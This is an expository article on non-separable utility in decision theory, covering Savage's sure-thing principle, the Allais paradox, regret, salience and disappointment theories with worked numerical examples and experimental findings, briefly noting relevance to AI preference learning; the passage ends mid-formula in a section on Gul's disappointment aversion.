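# Utilities that depend on alternatives and reference points, in decision theory and AI preference learning

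## What it means for utility to be separable

Decision theory studies how people and other agents choose, or ought to choose, among options whose results are uncertain. Its standard version, expected utility theory, gives each possible result a number, called its utility, and ranks options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. A result's utility depends only on the result itself. Winning nothing in a raffle has the same utility whether the player turned down a safe £2,400 to enter or had no other option, and whether the player came close to winning a fortune or never had a chance of one.

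Many people do not feel this way about their own results. They regret passing up an option, feel disappointed when a good gamble turns out badly, or count what they get as a gain or loss relative to what they expected. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have built theories in which such comparisons change the value of an outcome. The same issue arises in AI because developers train many systems on people's comparisons between outputs, using methods that assume something about how those people assign value.

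### Acts, states and the expected-utility formula

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the usual framework in 1954. An act is an option the chooser can take, a state is a way the world may turn out, and an outcome is what an act yields in a given state. In Savage's example, a businessman is considering buying a property whose value depends partly on the next presidential election. The acts are buying and not buying, the states are a Democratic and a Republican victory, and each combination of act and state has an outcome.

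Write f(Sᵢ) for what act f yields in state Sᵢ, Pr(Sᵢ) for the probability of that state, and u for utility. The expected utility of f is then

EU(f) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ) · u(f(Sᵢ)),

with the sum running over all the states. The theory holds that a rational person prefers f to g exactly when EU(f) is greater than EU(g). In the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s the probabilities are objective, as in a lottery with known odds; in Savage's they are the chooser's own degrees of belief.

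The formula has one term per state, and each term contains only the probability of that state and the utility of what the act yields there. Changing the prize in one state therefore changes only that state's term. This property is called separability across states, and it means that the value of an outcome in one state does not depend on what the same act would have yielded in other states.

### The sure-thing principle and the independence axiom

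Savage derived the formula from conditions on preference, one of which is mainly responsible for separability. His businessman asks himself whether he would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and finds that he would. He finds that he would also buy if he knew that the Republican would win. So he buys, without knowing who will win. Savage named this reasoning the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage left it informal and used it to motivate two formal axioms, P2 and P3.

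P2 concerns acts that agree in some states. Let f_E h be the act that yields what f yields if event E occurs, and what h yields if it does not. Then for any acts f, g, h and h′,

f_E h ≽ g_E h if and only if f_E h′ ≽ g_E h′,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". The two acts on the left differ only if E occurs. P2 requires that the preference between them survive when some other shared outcome replaces the one they share. In practice, then, a chooser can strike out every state in which two acts give the same thing and look only at the rest. Expected utility satisfies P2 because the shared states add identical terms to both sums, and these cancel.

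P3 requires a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses only when it rains can satisfy P2 but break P3, and Baccelli and Hartmann note that neither axiom implies the other. They also show that P2 is equivalent to a rule of case-by-case reasoning. Under this rule, if the states are divided into groups and f's outcomes are at least as good as g's in each group, with everything outside the group held equal, then f is at least as good as g overall. Most decision theorists now use "sure-thing principle" to mean P2 alone.

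The independence axiom does similar work for lotteries with known odds. Take two lotteries p and q, a third lottery r, and a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. The axiom states that

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r.

Suppose a weighted coin lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player gets p or q, depending on which option she chose. On tails, she gets r either way, so r should not affect her choice. Expected utility again satisfies the condition, because the expected utility of mixing p with r is α·EU(p) + (1−α)·EU(r), and the second term stays the same when q replaces p.

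Theorists usually attribute this axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern, but Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, observes that it is not among the axioms they published in 1947. The HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits it to Jacob Marschak in 1950 and, independently, to Paul Samuelson in 1952. Mongin also stresses that the independence axiom, which is about probabilities, is not mathematically equivalent to the sure-thing principle, which is about states. This difference matters for the most famous objection to both.

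### The Allais problem with 100 tickets

The French economist Maurice Allais raised that objection at a conference in Paris in 1952, using prizes in the hundreds of millions of francs. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) uses a version with smaller sums. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random, and four lotteries pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
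|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People choose first between L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4. Many take L2 in the first choice because it pays £2,400 for certain, and L3 in the second because a 33% chance of £2,500 looks better than a 34% chance of £2,400. On average, L1 pays £9 more than L2, and L3 pays £9 more than L4.

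No utility function can produce both choices. Multiply every expected utility by 100 to clear the fractions. Preferring L2 to L1 means

100u(£2,400) > u(£0) + 33u(£2,500) + 66u(£2,400),

and taking 66u(£2,400) from each side leaves

34u(£2,400) > u(£0) + 33u(£2,500).

Preferring L3 to L4 means

u(£0) + 33u(£2,500) + 66u(£0) > 34u(£2,400) + 66u(£0),

and taking 66u(£0) from each side leaves

u(£0) + 33u(£2,500) > 34u(£2,400).

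The two results contradict each other. The derivation puts no restriction on u, so the contradiction holds however cautious the person is and however quickly extra money loses its appeal.

In the table, L1 and L2 give the same prize on tickets 35–100, and L3 and L4 also match each other there. The sure-thing principle allows us to ignore those tickets, which makes the choice between L1 and L2 identical to the choice between L3 and L4. Someone who takes L2 and then L3 has let the value of what happens on tickets 1–34 depend on what would have happened on the others. Regret theory explains this by the prospect of regretting having refused a sure £2,400 and ended with nothing, while disappointment theory explains it by the disappointment of missing an almost certain prize.

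The share of people who choose this way varies between experiments. Bradley and Stefánsson describe the pattern as repeatedly confirmed. Mongin reports that K. R. MacCrimmon, who in 1968 gave 38 subjects a version with numbered balls in an urn, found it in about 40% of them. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023) report in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* that more people choose as expected utility requires when the display puts the shared outcome in its own column. Some violations may therefore come from failing to notice the common part. But MacCrimmon's display already showed the common part, so his 40% suggests that many violations have another cause. Savage at first made the choices Allais predicted, but changed his mind after laying the problem out on 100 tickets.

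Whether these preferences break the sure-thing principle depends, however, on how the prizes are assigned to tickets. Allais stated his problem in probabilities, and many layouts fit the same probabilities. The economist Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had picked one in which the shared outcomes cancel. The same objection applies to the table above. Let L3* pay £2,500 on tickets 35–67 and nothing on the rest, so that it has exactly the odds of L3. L3* and L4 now agree only on tickets 68–100, and removing those tickets leaves a choice quite unlike the one between L1 and L2. A person who prefers L2 to L1 and L3* to L4 therefore does not break the sure-thing principle by those two preferences alone.

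She still violates expected utility, since L3* has the same expected utility as L3, and she still violates the independence axiom, which does not depend on ticket numbers. Showing that she violates the sure-thing principle requires a further assumption that only the probabilities of the prizes matter, not which states they fall in. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this the reduction principle and suggests that the disagreement between Allais and Savage can be about this principle, or about transitivity (anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c), as much as about independence.

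### One kidney and two patients

A case about fairness suggests that separability can fail even without feelings such as regret and disappointment. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, whose need and claim are equal. Many people would rather toss a fair coin than give the kidney to either patient directly, because with a toss the patient who dies will have had a real chance of living. Diamond (1967) raised the underlying problem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, as an objection to John Harsanyi's proposal to rank social policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The kidney version comes from Bradley and Stefánsson.

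Suppose that utility attaches to who gets the kidney and to nothing else. To prefer the toss to both direct awards, a person needs

u(Ann) < ½u(Ann) + ½u(Bob) and u(Bob) < ½u(Ann) + ½u(Bob).

The first inequality reduces to u(Ann) < u(Bob) and the second to u(Bob) < u(Ann). They can't both hold, because an average of two numbers can't be larger than both of them.

The sure-thing principle leads to the same clash without any arithmetic.

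| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Award to Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Award to Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Toss | Ann | Bob |
| Toss with the sides swapped | Bob | Ann |

The toss and the award to Ann both give Ann the kidney on heads. If both gave it to Bob on heads instead, the toss would become the award to Bob, and the award to Ann would become the swapped toss. So under the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers the toss over the award to Ann must also prefer the award to Bob over the swapped toss. But a believer in fair chances prefers the swapped toss, because it is just as fair as the original.

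Bradley and Stefánsson treat the Allais and kidney preferences as instances of what they call counterfactual-dependent preference, in which the value of what happens depends on what would or could have happened. Whether such preferences are rational is a separate question from whether they fit the formula.

### Samuelson's argument

The economist Samuelson (1952) gave the best-known defence of separability in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*. He accepted expected utility theory late, and Moscati (2016), in *Retrospectives*, describes him as at first a severe critic of it. Suppose that A₁ is at least as good as B₁, and A₂ at least as good as B₂. Samuelson argued that a coin toss that gives A₁ on heads and A₂ on tails should then be at least as good as one that gives B₁ on heads and B₂ on tails. Exactly one side of the coin will come up, so he saw no reason why the choice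 between A₁ and B₁ should be "contaminated" by the choice between A₂ and B₂.

The argument relies on a contrast with ordinary goods. Bread and butter affect each other's value because people eat them together. Nobody receives both the heads prize and the tails prize, so it is hard to see how one could affect the value of the other.

Allais replied at the Paris conference that this argument confuses the moments before and after the coin falls. Only one prize is left after it falls, but until then the chooser holds the whole gamble and can care how its parts go together. A lottery r might complement p better than it complements q, even though she will never collect on both r and the lottery paired with it. According to Mongin, Allais was the only participant who saw that Samuelson had moved from one moment to the other.

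Bradley and Stefánsson find a different gap in Samuelson's reasoning. It rests on the idea that only what actually happens matters, which they call ethical actualism, and this idea alone does not imply separability. Suppose a patient must choose between two drugs. If she recovers, she is equally well off on either. If she does not, drug A leaves her with slightly worse side effects than drug B. A is worse in the only state where the drugs differ, so separability favours B. Yet if A makes recovery much more likely, she has good reason to take it, even if she doesn't care at all about what might have been. Savage's framework excludes such cases by requiring that the chooser's act have no influence on which state occurs, so the drug case no longer counts against separability. This requirement does not answer someone who defends tossing a coin for the kidney, because she rejects Samuelson's starting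 point. To her, what happens when someone dies after a fair toss is different from what happens when someone dies after a direct award.

### Comparisons with other options, other states and a prior level

The theories that give up the standard view differ in what they compare an outcome with, as a single cell of the ticket table shows. Someone who chooses L1 and draws ticket 1 receives £0. She can compare this with the £2,400 in the same column, which L2 would have paid on the same ticket. This is the comparison behind regret. She can also compare it with the £2,400 or £2,500 elsewhere in the same row, which L1 would have paid on any of the other 99 tickets. This is the comparison behind disappointment. Or she can compare it with a reference point, a level fixed before the draw that lies outside the table, such as the money she already had. The kidney case also involves a comparison along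 a row, since Ann's getting the kidney on heads is better when the same option would have given it to Bob on tails.

Comparisons along a row violate separability across states, while comparisons down a column violate menu independence, the assumption that an option's value does not depend on which other options were available. If we replace L2 with an option that pays nothing on ticket 1, the holder of that ticket has nothing to regret, but she is as disappointed as before because L1 has not changed. If we instead keep L2 and cut every prize in L1 to zero, she still feels regret but is no longer disappointed.

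Regret theory shows that an agent can give up menu independence and keep separability. In the form that Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan give for options that share the same states, a person prefers x to y when

Σ pᵢ · g(u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ)) > 0.

Here pᵢ is the probability of state i, xᵢ and yᵢ are what the two options yield in it, and g is an increasing function that turns a difference in utility into a strength of regret or relief, with g(−d) = −g(d). If g is linear, the rule reduces to expected utility. Otherwise x has a value only relative to y. Because g(0) = 0, any state in which the options give the same outcome still drops out of the sum, as the sure-thing principle requires. The rule therefore cannot produce the Allais choices on the shared tickets of L1 to L4. It can produce them when each lottery has its own separate draw, because the outcomes the lotteries have in common then no longer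 always occur together.

In disappointment theory, by contrast, the value of L1 depends only on L1's own prizes and probabilities, not on the menu. But the £0 on ticket 1 counts for less when the other tickets pay well, so the shared column no longer cancels.

The names of these conditions can be confusing. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan call the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but other writers, including the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, use that phrase for a condition on menus.

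Utility can depend on a reference point without violating either assumption. If the reference point is the chooser's present wealth and doesn't change while she decides, each outcome still has a single utility, and the expected-utility formula still applies, with gains and losses in place of totals. If the reference point is instead what she expects from the gamble she has chosen, it changes when the gamble's other prizes change, so the utility of each outcome again depends on those prizes.

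## Regret theory and the option not chosen

Three versions of regret theory appeared in 1982. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published *Regret Theory*, and the mathematician Peter Fishburn published a more abstract theory of preferences that need not be transitive. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, David Bell suggested that money alone does not describe everything a person gets from a gamble. Someone who learns that another option would have paid more may feel a loss, and may give up some money in advance to avoid that feeling. The usual explanation for departures from expected utility had been that people find it too hard to be consistent, but on Bell's account, some of these departures are attempts to avoid regret.

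### How the rule works

In Loomes and Sugden's version, u(x) is the utility of receiving x without having chosen it, which they call choiceless utility. Suppose a person picks A, which pays a in the state that occurs, when B would have paid b. Her utility is then u(a) + R(u(a) − u(b)). The function R is negative when she has done worse than she could have (regret) and positive when she has done better (rejoicing). Had she picked B, she would have had u(b) + R(u(b) − u(a)). Write d for u(a) − u(b). Subtracting the second total from the first gives A's net advantage in that state:

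Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

She prefers A to B when the probability-weighted sum of these advantages is positive:

Σ pₛ · Q(u(aₛ) − u(bₛ)) > 0.

The definition implies that Q(−d) = −Q(d), a property called skew-symmetry. Whatever A gains on B in a state, B loses to A, so her preference does not depend on which option she considers first. The definition also implies that Q(0) = 0, so states where both options have the same payoff drop out of the comparison. Loomes and Sugden add that Q is increasing and that it is convex for gains, so a gap of 2 counts for more than twice as much as a gap of 1. Most of the theory's distinctive predictions come from convexity, which is the psychological assumption that people mind one large regret more than several small ones adding up to the same amount.

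For example, suppose a person has u(x) = x, and Q(d) is d² for gains and −d² for losses. She is offered a £1 ticket with a 1% chance of a £100 prize, which is a fair price. Compared with keeping her pound, the ticket puts her £99 ahead with probability 0.01 and £1 behind with probability 0.99. The sum is 0.01 × 99² − 0.99 × 1² = 97.02, so she buys it. She is then offered insurance for £1 against a 1% risk of losing £100. Compared with going uninsured, the policy leaves her £99 better off if the loss happens and £1 worse off if it doesn't. The sum is the same, so she buys that too. Expected utility theory has trouble explaining people who do both, because buying the ticket at that price requires a utility function that curves upwards, and buying the insurance requires one that curves downwards.

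Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derived a form of the theory from axioms close to Savage's. For choices between two acts, he dropped transitivity and strengthened some of the other axioms. The rule above still satisfies a weak form of transitivity. If A pays at least as much as B in every state, and she prefers B to C, then she prefers A to C, because raising any of B's payments can only raise the sum.

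In 1987 Loomes and Sugden also proposed a more general rule, which replaces Q(u(a) − u(b)) with any skew-symmetric function Ψ(a, b). Its main requirement is again a kind of convexity, which means that Ψ(x, z) must be larger than Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z) when x > y > z. When the options' outcomes are drawn independently, Fishburn's theory is a special case of this rule.

### The Allais lotteries on shared and separate draws

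We can apply the same Q to the four Allais lotteries. In hundreds of pounds, the prizes are 0, 24 and 25. On the shared tickets, L1 pays 24 less than L2 on ticket 1, 1 more on each of tickets 2–34 and the same on the rest. Summing Q over the tickets gives −24² + 33 × 1² = −543, so she takes L2. L3 and L4 differ by exactly the same amounts on the same tickets, so she takes L4. An expected-utility maximiser could also make this pair of choices.

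If each lottery instead has its own draw, the first choice does not change, because L2 pays 24 whatever happens, but the second does, because any prize of L3 can now occur alongside any prize of L4.

| L3 pays | L4 pays | Probability | Q | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 0.1122 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.2178 | 625 | 136.13 |
| 0 | 24 | 0.2278 | −576 | −131.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4422 | 0 | 0 |

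The total is about 5.02, so she takes L3, and the Allais pattern appears.

What Q must look like for this to happen can be worked out in general. Let a = u(£2,400) − u(£0) and b = u(£2,500) − u(£2,400). Taking L2 over L1 requires Q(a) > 33Q(b). Taking L3 over L4 on separate draws requires

0.2178Q(a + b) + 0.1122Q(b) > 0.2278Q(a).

Split the right-hand side into 0.2178Q(a) + 0.01Q(a). The first condition makes 0.01Q(a) larger than 0.33Q(b). Putting that in and dividing by 0.2178 leaves

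Q(a + b) > Q(a) + Q(b).

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan derive this condition, called super-additivity, from the version of the problem with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. They describe it as sufficient when combined with the preference for the sure prize. That claim is slightly too strong, because someone with a firm preference for L2 will still take L4 if Q is only barely super-additive.

The worked example also gives a reason for the Allais pattern to fade when the prizes are small. It combines a logarithmic utility function with a particular Q, and one parameter acts roughly like a person's starting wealth. For one setting of Q, the Allais choices disappear once that parameter passes about $21,000, even with prizes in the millions. A person with less starting wealth would stop making those choices only at smaller prizes.

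Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan conclude that people who switch to the expected-utility choices when the shared outcome has its own column are not using regret theory, since the new layout leaves the odds unchanged. This assumes that people still think of the lotteries as independent. If they instead read each column as tickets shared by both lotteries, regret theory predicts the switch.

### A cycle among three gambles

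Take three equally likely states and three options, with u and Q as before.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each option pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so expected utility ranks them equally. Compared with B, A is behind by 1 in two states and ahead by 2 in the third. The sum is (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3, so A beats B. The differences between B and C, and between C and A, follow the same pattern, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, and the preferences form a cycle.

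If every outcome of B rises by 0.1, A is behind by 1.1 in two states and ahead by 1.9 in the third. She still prefers A, because (−1.21 − 1.21 + 3.61)/3 is positive, at about 0.40, even though B now pays 1.1, 2.1 or 3.1 with the same probabilities as A pays 1, 2 or 3. This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payment and a better chance of reaching some. The bonus can rise to about 0.24 before she switches to B. She would never choose an option that pays less in every state, because every term of the sum would be negative.

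Both results depend on the options sharing states. If A, B and C each had a separate draw, she would be indifferent between them, and any bonus for B would make her prefer it. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that when draws are independent, regret theory is consistent with stochastic dominance, and is also transitive if Q is from the hyperbolic sine family. Each option then has its own score, as in expected utility. With shared states, even this Q produces the cycle above.

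Cycles of this kind let regret theory explain preference reversals, which David Grether and Charles Plott documented in 1979. People often choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a long shot, yet ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Suppose the long shot pays 9 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, while the safer bet pays 5 in states 1 and 2 and nothing in state 3. The long shot pays 4 more than the safer bet in state 1, 5 less in state 2 and the same in state 3. Squaring these differences gives 16 − 25, which is negative, so she picks the safer bet. If someone then offers her a sure 3 for either bet, she keeps the long shot, since 36 − 9 − 9 is positive, but sells the safer bet, since 4 + 4 − 9 is negative.

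### The money pump and larger menus

Philosophers and economists have long objected to cyclic preferences because a trader can exploit them. Suppose the person above holds A. She pays a fee of 0.2 to swap A for C, another 0.2 to swap C for B, and another 0.2 to swap B for A, because she prefers the new option each time. She then holds A again and is 0.6 poorer whatever happens. The calculation with the bonus shows that she would accept any fee up to about 0.24 for each swap.

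One answer is that the trader has changed the menu. In regret theory, her preference for A over B applies when A and B are the only options. If she foresees all three trades, she has three options to compare, which the rule for pairs does not cover. Sugden extended his axioms to larger menus by letting the preference between two acts depend on what else is available. In 1994 John Quiggin proposed measuring regret against the best available outcome in each state.

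We can apply Quiggin's idea by subtracting from each payment the square of its shortfall from that best outcome. When only two options are on offer, this gives the original rule with Q(d) = d + d² for gains, which produces the same cycle. When A, B and C are all on offer, the best outcome in every state is 3. Each option falls short of it by 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so all three tie, and she has no reason to pay for a swap.

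This protects her only if she takes all the trades into account. If each offer is a surprise and she compares only the two options on offer, she still completes the cycle of trades. But by the third trade the trader is selling her the gamble she began with, so she would have to keep forgetting the earlier trades to be exploited repeatedly.

More seriously, a trader can exploit the extended rule itself. With only A and B on offer, the shortfalls are 1, 1 and 0 for A (squares summing to 2) and 0, 0 and 2 for B (summing to 4), so she prefers A. Suppose option D is added, which pays 4 in state 1 and nothing in the others. The shortfalls become 3, 1 and 0 for A (squares summing to 10) and 2, 0 and 2 for B (summing to 8). She now prefers B, though she would never take D, which does far worse than either. A trader who can add and withdraw D could charge her for moving from A to B and then for moving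 back. She avoids this only if she keeps comparing her results with D after it is withdrawn. Letting her preferences depend on the menu therefore blocks the original money pump, but leaves her open to exploitation by anyone who controls the menu.

Defenders can also deny that there is a cycle. If getting A after turning down B is a different outcome from getting A after turning down C, her three preferences are not about the same three outcomes. This fits Bell's view that money is an incomplete description of the outcome. But transitivity then rules out very little, since a change of menu always changes the outcomes. Redescribing the outcomes also does not stop the trader from ending up with her money.

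### Regret or attention?

Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a theory in 2012 that also compares options state by state but has nothing to do with regret. According to their salience theory, a person's attention goes to the states in which the two options pay very different amounts, and she gives those states more weight than their probabilities justify. She prefers x to y when

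Σ pₛ · f(σ(xₛ, yₛ)) · [v(xₛ) − v(yₛ)] > 0,

where v is the value of a payment, σ measures how much the pair of payments stands out, and f turns this into a weight.

Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, prove that the 1982 form of regret theory is a special case of salience theory. They set v equal to choiceless utility, apart from a constant, measure salience by the size of the utility gap d, and weight each gap by Q(d)/d, so that the weighted gap equals Q(d). Because Q is convex for gains, Q(d)/d rises with d, so larger gaps get more weight, as salience theory requires.

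In the choice between A and B, the gaps are 1, 1 and 2. With Q(d) = d², the weight is the gap itself, and rescaling the weights to sum to one gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Under these weights, A is worth 2.25 and B is worth 1.75. Someone who fears regret and judges the odds correctly makes the same choice as someone who feels no regret but gives the third state the same probability as the other two combined.

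The converse does not hold, because salience can also depend on the level of the payments. In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's leading example, σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ), with θ a positive constant, so the gap between 1 and 2 stands out more than the gap between 101 and 102. Let v be linear. If one payment is a gain and the other a loss, raising both by the same small amount leaves the salience unchanged, which the 1982 theory can match only with a linear utility function. If both are gains, raising them lowers the salience, which the theory can match only if utility flattens as payments grow, so no single utility function fits both cases.

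The general 1987 form of regret theory covers salience theory if a wider gap between payoffs is always more salient than a narrower gap inside it. For x > y > z, the gap from x to z then gets more weight than the gap from x to y or the gap from y to z, which yields the convexity condition on Ψ.

These results limit what we can learn from pairwise choices. A cycle or an Allais pattern might come from regret, attention, or similarity judgments. *Similarity Judgments in Choice under Uncertainty* (1998) reinterprets regret theory's predictions as effects of judging how similar outcomes are. A person who ignored the gaps of 1 as too small to matter and decided based on the gap of 2 would also choose in a cycle.

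Feedback can help separate regret from other explanations, such as how much a gamble's prizes stand out. A person who takes a sure sum and never learns how the rejected gamble came out has less to regret, but the prizes stood out just as much when she was choosing. In *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017) studied the effect of feedback experimentally and found that regret aversion predominated, but the risk attitudes that regret theory predicts did not.

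### Experiments on cycles and correlation

Most early evidence against expected utility came from experiments that could not distinguish between its rivals. Loomes and Sugden (1987) therefore designed an experiment to test for regret and disappointment and compare their importance. With Chris Starmer, they then tested for cycles in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991). Subjects made pairwise choices among sets of three options defined over the same states. Careless choices can produce cycles by accident, so the researchers compared how often cycles occurred in the predicted direction and in the opposite one, and found that the predicted cycles were more common.

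However, error can produce such an imbalance even when nobody has cyclic preferences. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but people choose wrongly 10% of the time in the first two pairs and 30% of the time in the third, which is harder to judge. Then 24.3% of people (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3) will appear to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, while only 0.7% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7) will show the opposite cycle.

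In *Risky decision making*, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used a statistical model that separates true preferences from errors of this kind. They tested whether people choose in a cycle when they overlook stochastic dominance in a complicated choice but notice it in two simpler ones, so their gambles were not a test of regret theory. In the complicated choice, many undergraduates take an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12 over a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12, even though the second gamble is better. The study replicated the earlier findings well, but according to the model, very few participants, if any, had truly intransitive preferences.

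Starmer and Sugden found another problem with the evidence for regret, an effect they called event-splitting. People tend to give a prize more weight when the display divides the event that yields it into two columns. The Allais lotteries show how this can look like regret. In the original layout, L4's £2,400 fills two columns, ticket 1 and tickets 2–34. If L3 is replaced with L3*, which has the same odds but pays its £2,500 on tickets 35–67, regret theory predicts a switch from L4 to L3*, because the sum over the tickets goes from −543 to 33 × 625 − 34 × 576 = 1,041. But L4's prize now fills only one column, so event-splitting predicts the same switch. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep ticket 1 in its own column in both displays.

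In *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects* (1993), Starmer and Sugden separated juxtaposition effects, which regret theory predicts, from event-splitting effects. They found strong event-splitting effects, and little remained of the juxtaposition effect once they controlled for them. The same problem arose with salience theory, whose supporters had reported that choices change with the correlation between lotteries. In *Salience or Event-Splitting?*, Moritz Loewenfeld and Jiakun Zheng retested this with Allais problems and pairs of lotteries with equal means and variances but opposite skew. They found no consistent effect of correlation after controlling for event-splitting. This also counts against regret theory, since both theories predict that choices depend on which payments fall in the same state.

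Direct measurements of Q have been more favorable to the theory. In 2010, Han Bleichrodt, Alessandra Cillo and Enrico Diecidue estimated individuals' utility and regret functions with a method that works even if preferences are intransitive. They found that people are disproportionately averse to large regrets, even after controlling for event-splitting.

*A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) later reported a more demanding test. The researchers measured each subject's preferences under models based on regret and on similarity, then used the measurements to build choices for that subject. Ordinary experiments give everyone the same gambles, so they can miss cycles that appear only at prizes suited to the individual. Although the tailored design gave the theory its best chance, the researchers still saw only a few intransitive choices.

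Prospect theory predicted the choices better. It treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and it gives up separability but keeps transitivity. Baillon and colleagues suggest that regret theory may fail because it lets an outcome's value depend on what the other option pays in the same state, but not on what the chosen option pays in other states.

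## Disappointment theory and the outcomes a gamble did not yield

In disappointment theories, the value of an outcome depends on what the chosen gamble would have paid in other states, not on the rejected options. Bell's *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985) gives the example of a $10,000 lottery prize, which may make the winner much happier if it is the top prize than if it is the lowest. People who foresee this may pay a premium to avoid gambles that are likely to disappoint them, and Bell thought such premiums could explain some of the known departures from expected utility. Later theories differ mainly in the benchmark against which an outcome counts as disappointing.

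### Bell's rule and the Allais tickets

Take a gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller sum y otherwise. Bell used the gamble's average payment as the benchmark. A winner gets x plus a bonus of e for every pound by which x exceeds the average, which is her elation. A loser gets y minus a penalty of d for every pound by which y falls short. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul's theory of disappointment aversion by the tradeoff method*, write the resulting value as

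px + (1 − p)y + (e − d)p(1 − p)(x − y).

Payments above the average and payments below it always balance out, so only the difference between d and e matters. Writing k for d − e gives a rule that also works for gambles with more than two prizes:

value = mean − k × expected shortfall below the mean.

We can apply this to the four Allais lotteries. In L1, ticket 1 falls £2,409 short of the mean and each of the 66 tickets paying £2,400 falls £9 short, so the expected shortfall is (2,409 + 66 × 9)/100 = £30.03.

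| | Mean | Expected shortfall | Value when k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2,409 | 30.03 | 2,394.0 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400.0 |
| L3 | 825 | 552.75 | 548.6 |
| L4 | 816 | 538.56 | 546.7 |

She takes L2 and then L3, which is the Allais pattern. L2 is better than L1 when 30.03k is more than 9, so k must be above about 0.30. L3 is better than L4 when the extra shortfall of 14.19k is less than 9, so k must be below about 0.63. A person with a stronger dislike of disappointment would take the safer lottery both times.

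When k is above 1, the rule violates stochastic dominance, because it gives a negative value to some gambles that can't lose money. A chance p of winning x, with nothing otherwise, has a mean of px and an expected shortfall of p(1 − p)x, so its value is px × (1 − k(1 − p)). This is negative whenever p is less than 1 − 1/k. With k = 1.5, a free ticket with a 1% chance of £2,500 is worth about −£12, and she would pay to avoid it. She would also turn down a free 30% chance of £2,500, which is harder to explain as not wanting to get her hopes up. The values of k that produce the Allais pattern are all below 1, so the rule can explain that pattern without this defect.

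### Loomes and Sugden's version

Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, replaced money with utility and allowed disappointment to grow out of proportion to the shortfall. If Ū is the gamble's expected utility, its value is

Σ pᵢ · [u(xᵢ) + D(u(xᵢ) − Ū)].

The function D is positive for elation and negative for disappointment, and D(−h) = −D(h). If D were linear, elation and disappointment would cancel out, leaving expected utility. As Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt describe it, D is convex for gains and concave for losses, so one large disappointment hurts more than several small ones with the same total shortfall.

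For example, if utility is measured in hundreds of pounds and D(h) is 0.02h² for elation and −0.02h² for disappointment, L1 is worth about £2,398, against £2,400 for L2, because ticket 1 would be very disappointing. L3 is worth about £919 and L4 about £899. Both are worth more than their means because winning a long shot brings more elation than losing it brings disappointment. With prizes of this size, the example also satisfies stochastic dominance.

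If L3 and L4 had the same mean, Bell's linear rule with a positive k would always favour L4, which has the smaller shortfall. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, report that Loomes and Sugden themselves noted that a linear function cannot explain Allais-type choices between options with equal means, but a curved one can.

The example does not fit Laciana and Weber's description of the curve, however, in which each extra unit of shortfall adds less disappointment than the one before. If D grew with the square root of the gap, L1 would be worth slightly more than its mean, and she would choose it over L2. Laciana and Weber's model needs diminishing increases in disappointment because it compares each outcome with the best prize in the gamble. With that benchmark, and with money standing in for utility, the Allais choices require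 that increasing a shortfall from £2,400 to £2,500 adds less disappointment than a £100 shortfall causes by itself. Laciana and Weber also find that the curve for regret must bend the opposite way from the curve for disappointment. These conclusions depend on the benchmark, so they do not apply to theories that use the mean.

### Gul's certainty equivalent

Gul (1991) used the gamble's certainty equivalent as the benchmark, which is the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Let v be the utility of that sum. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, show that Gul's definition of v is equivalent to the balance

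E[(u(X) − v)⁺] = (1 + β) · E[(v − u(X))⁺],

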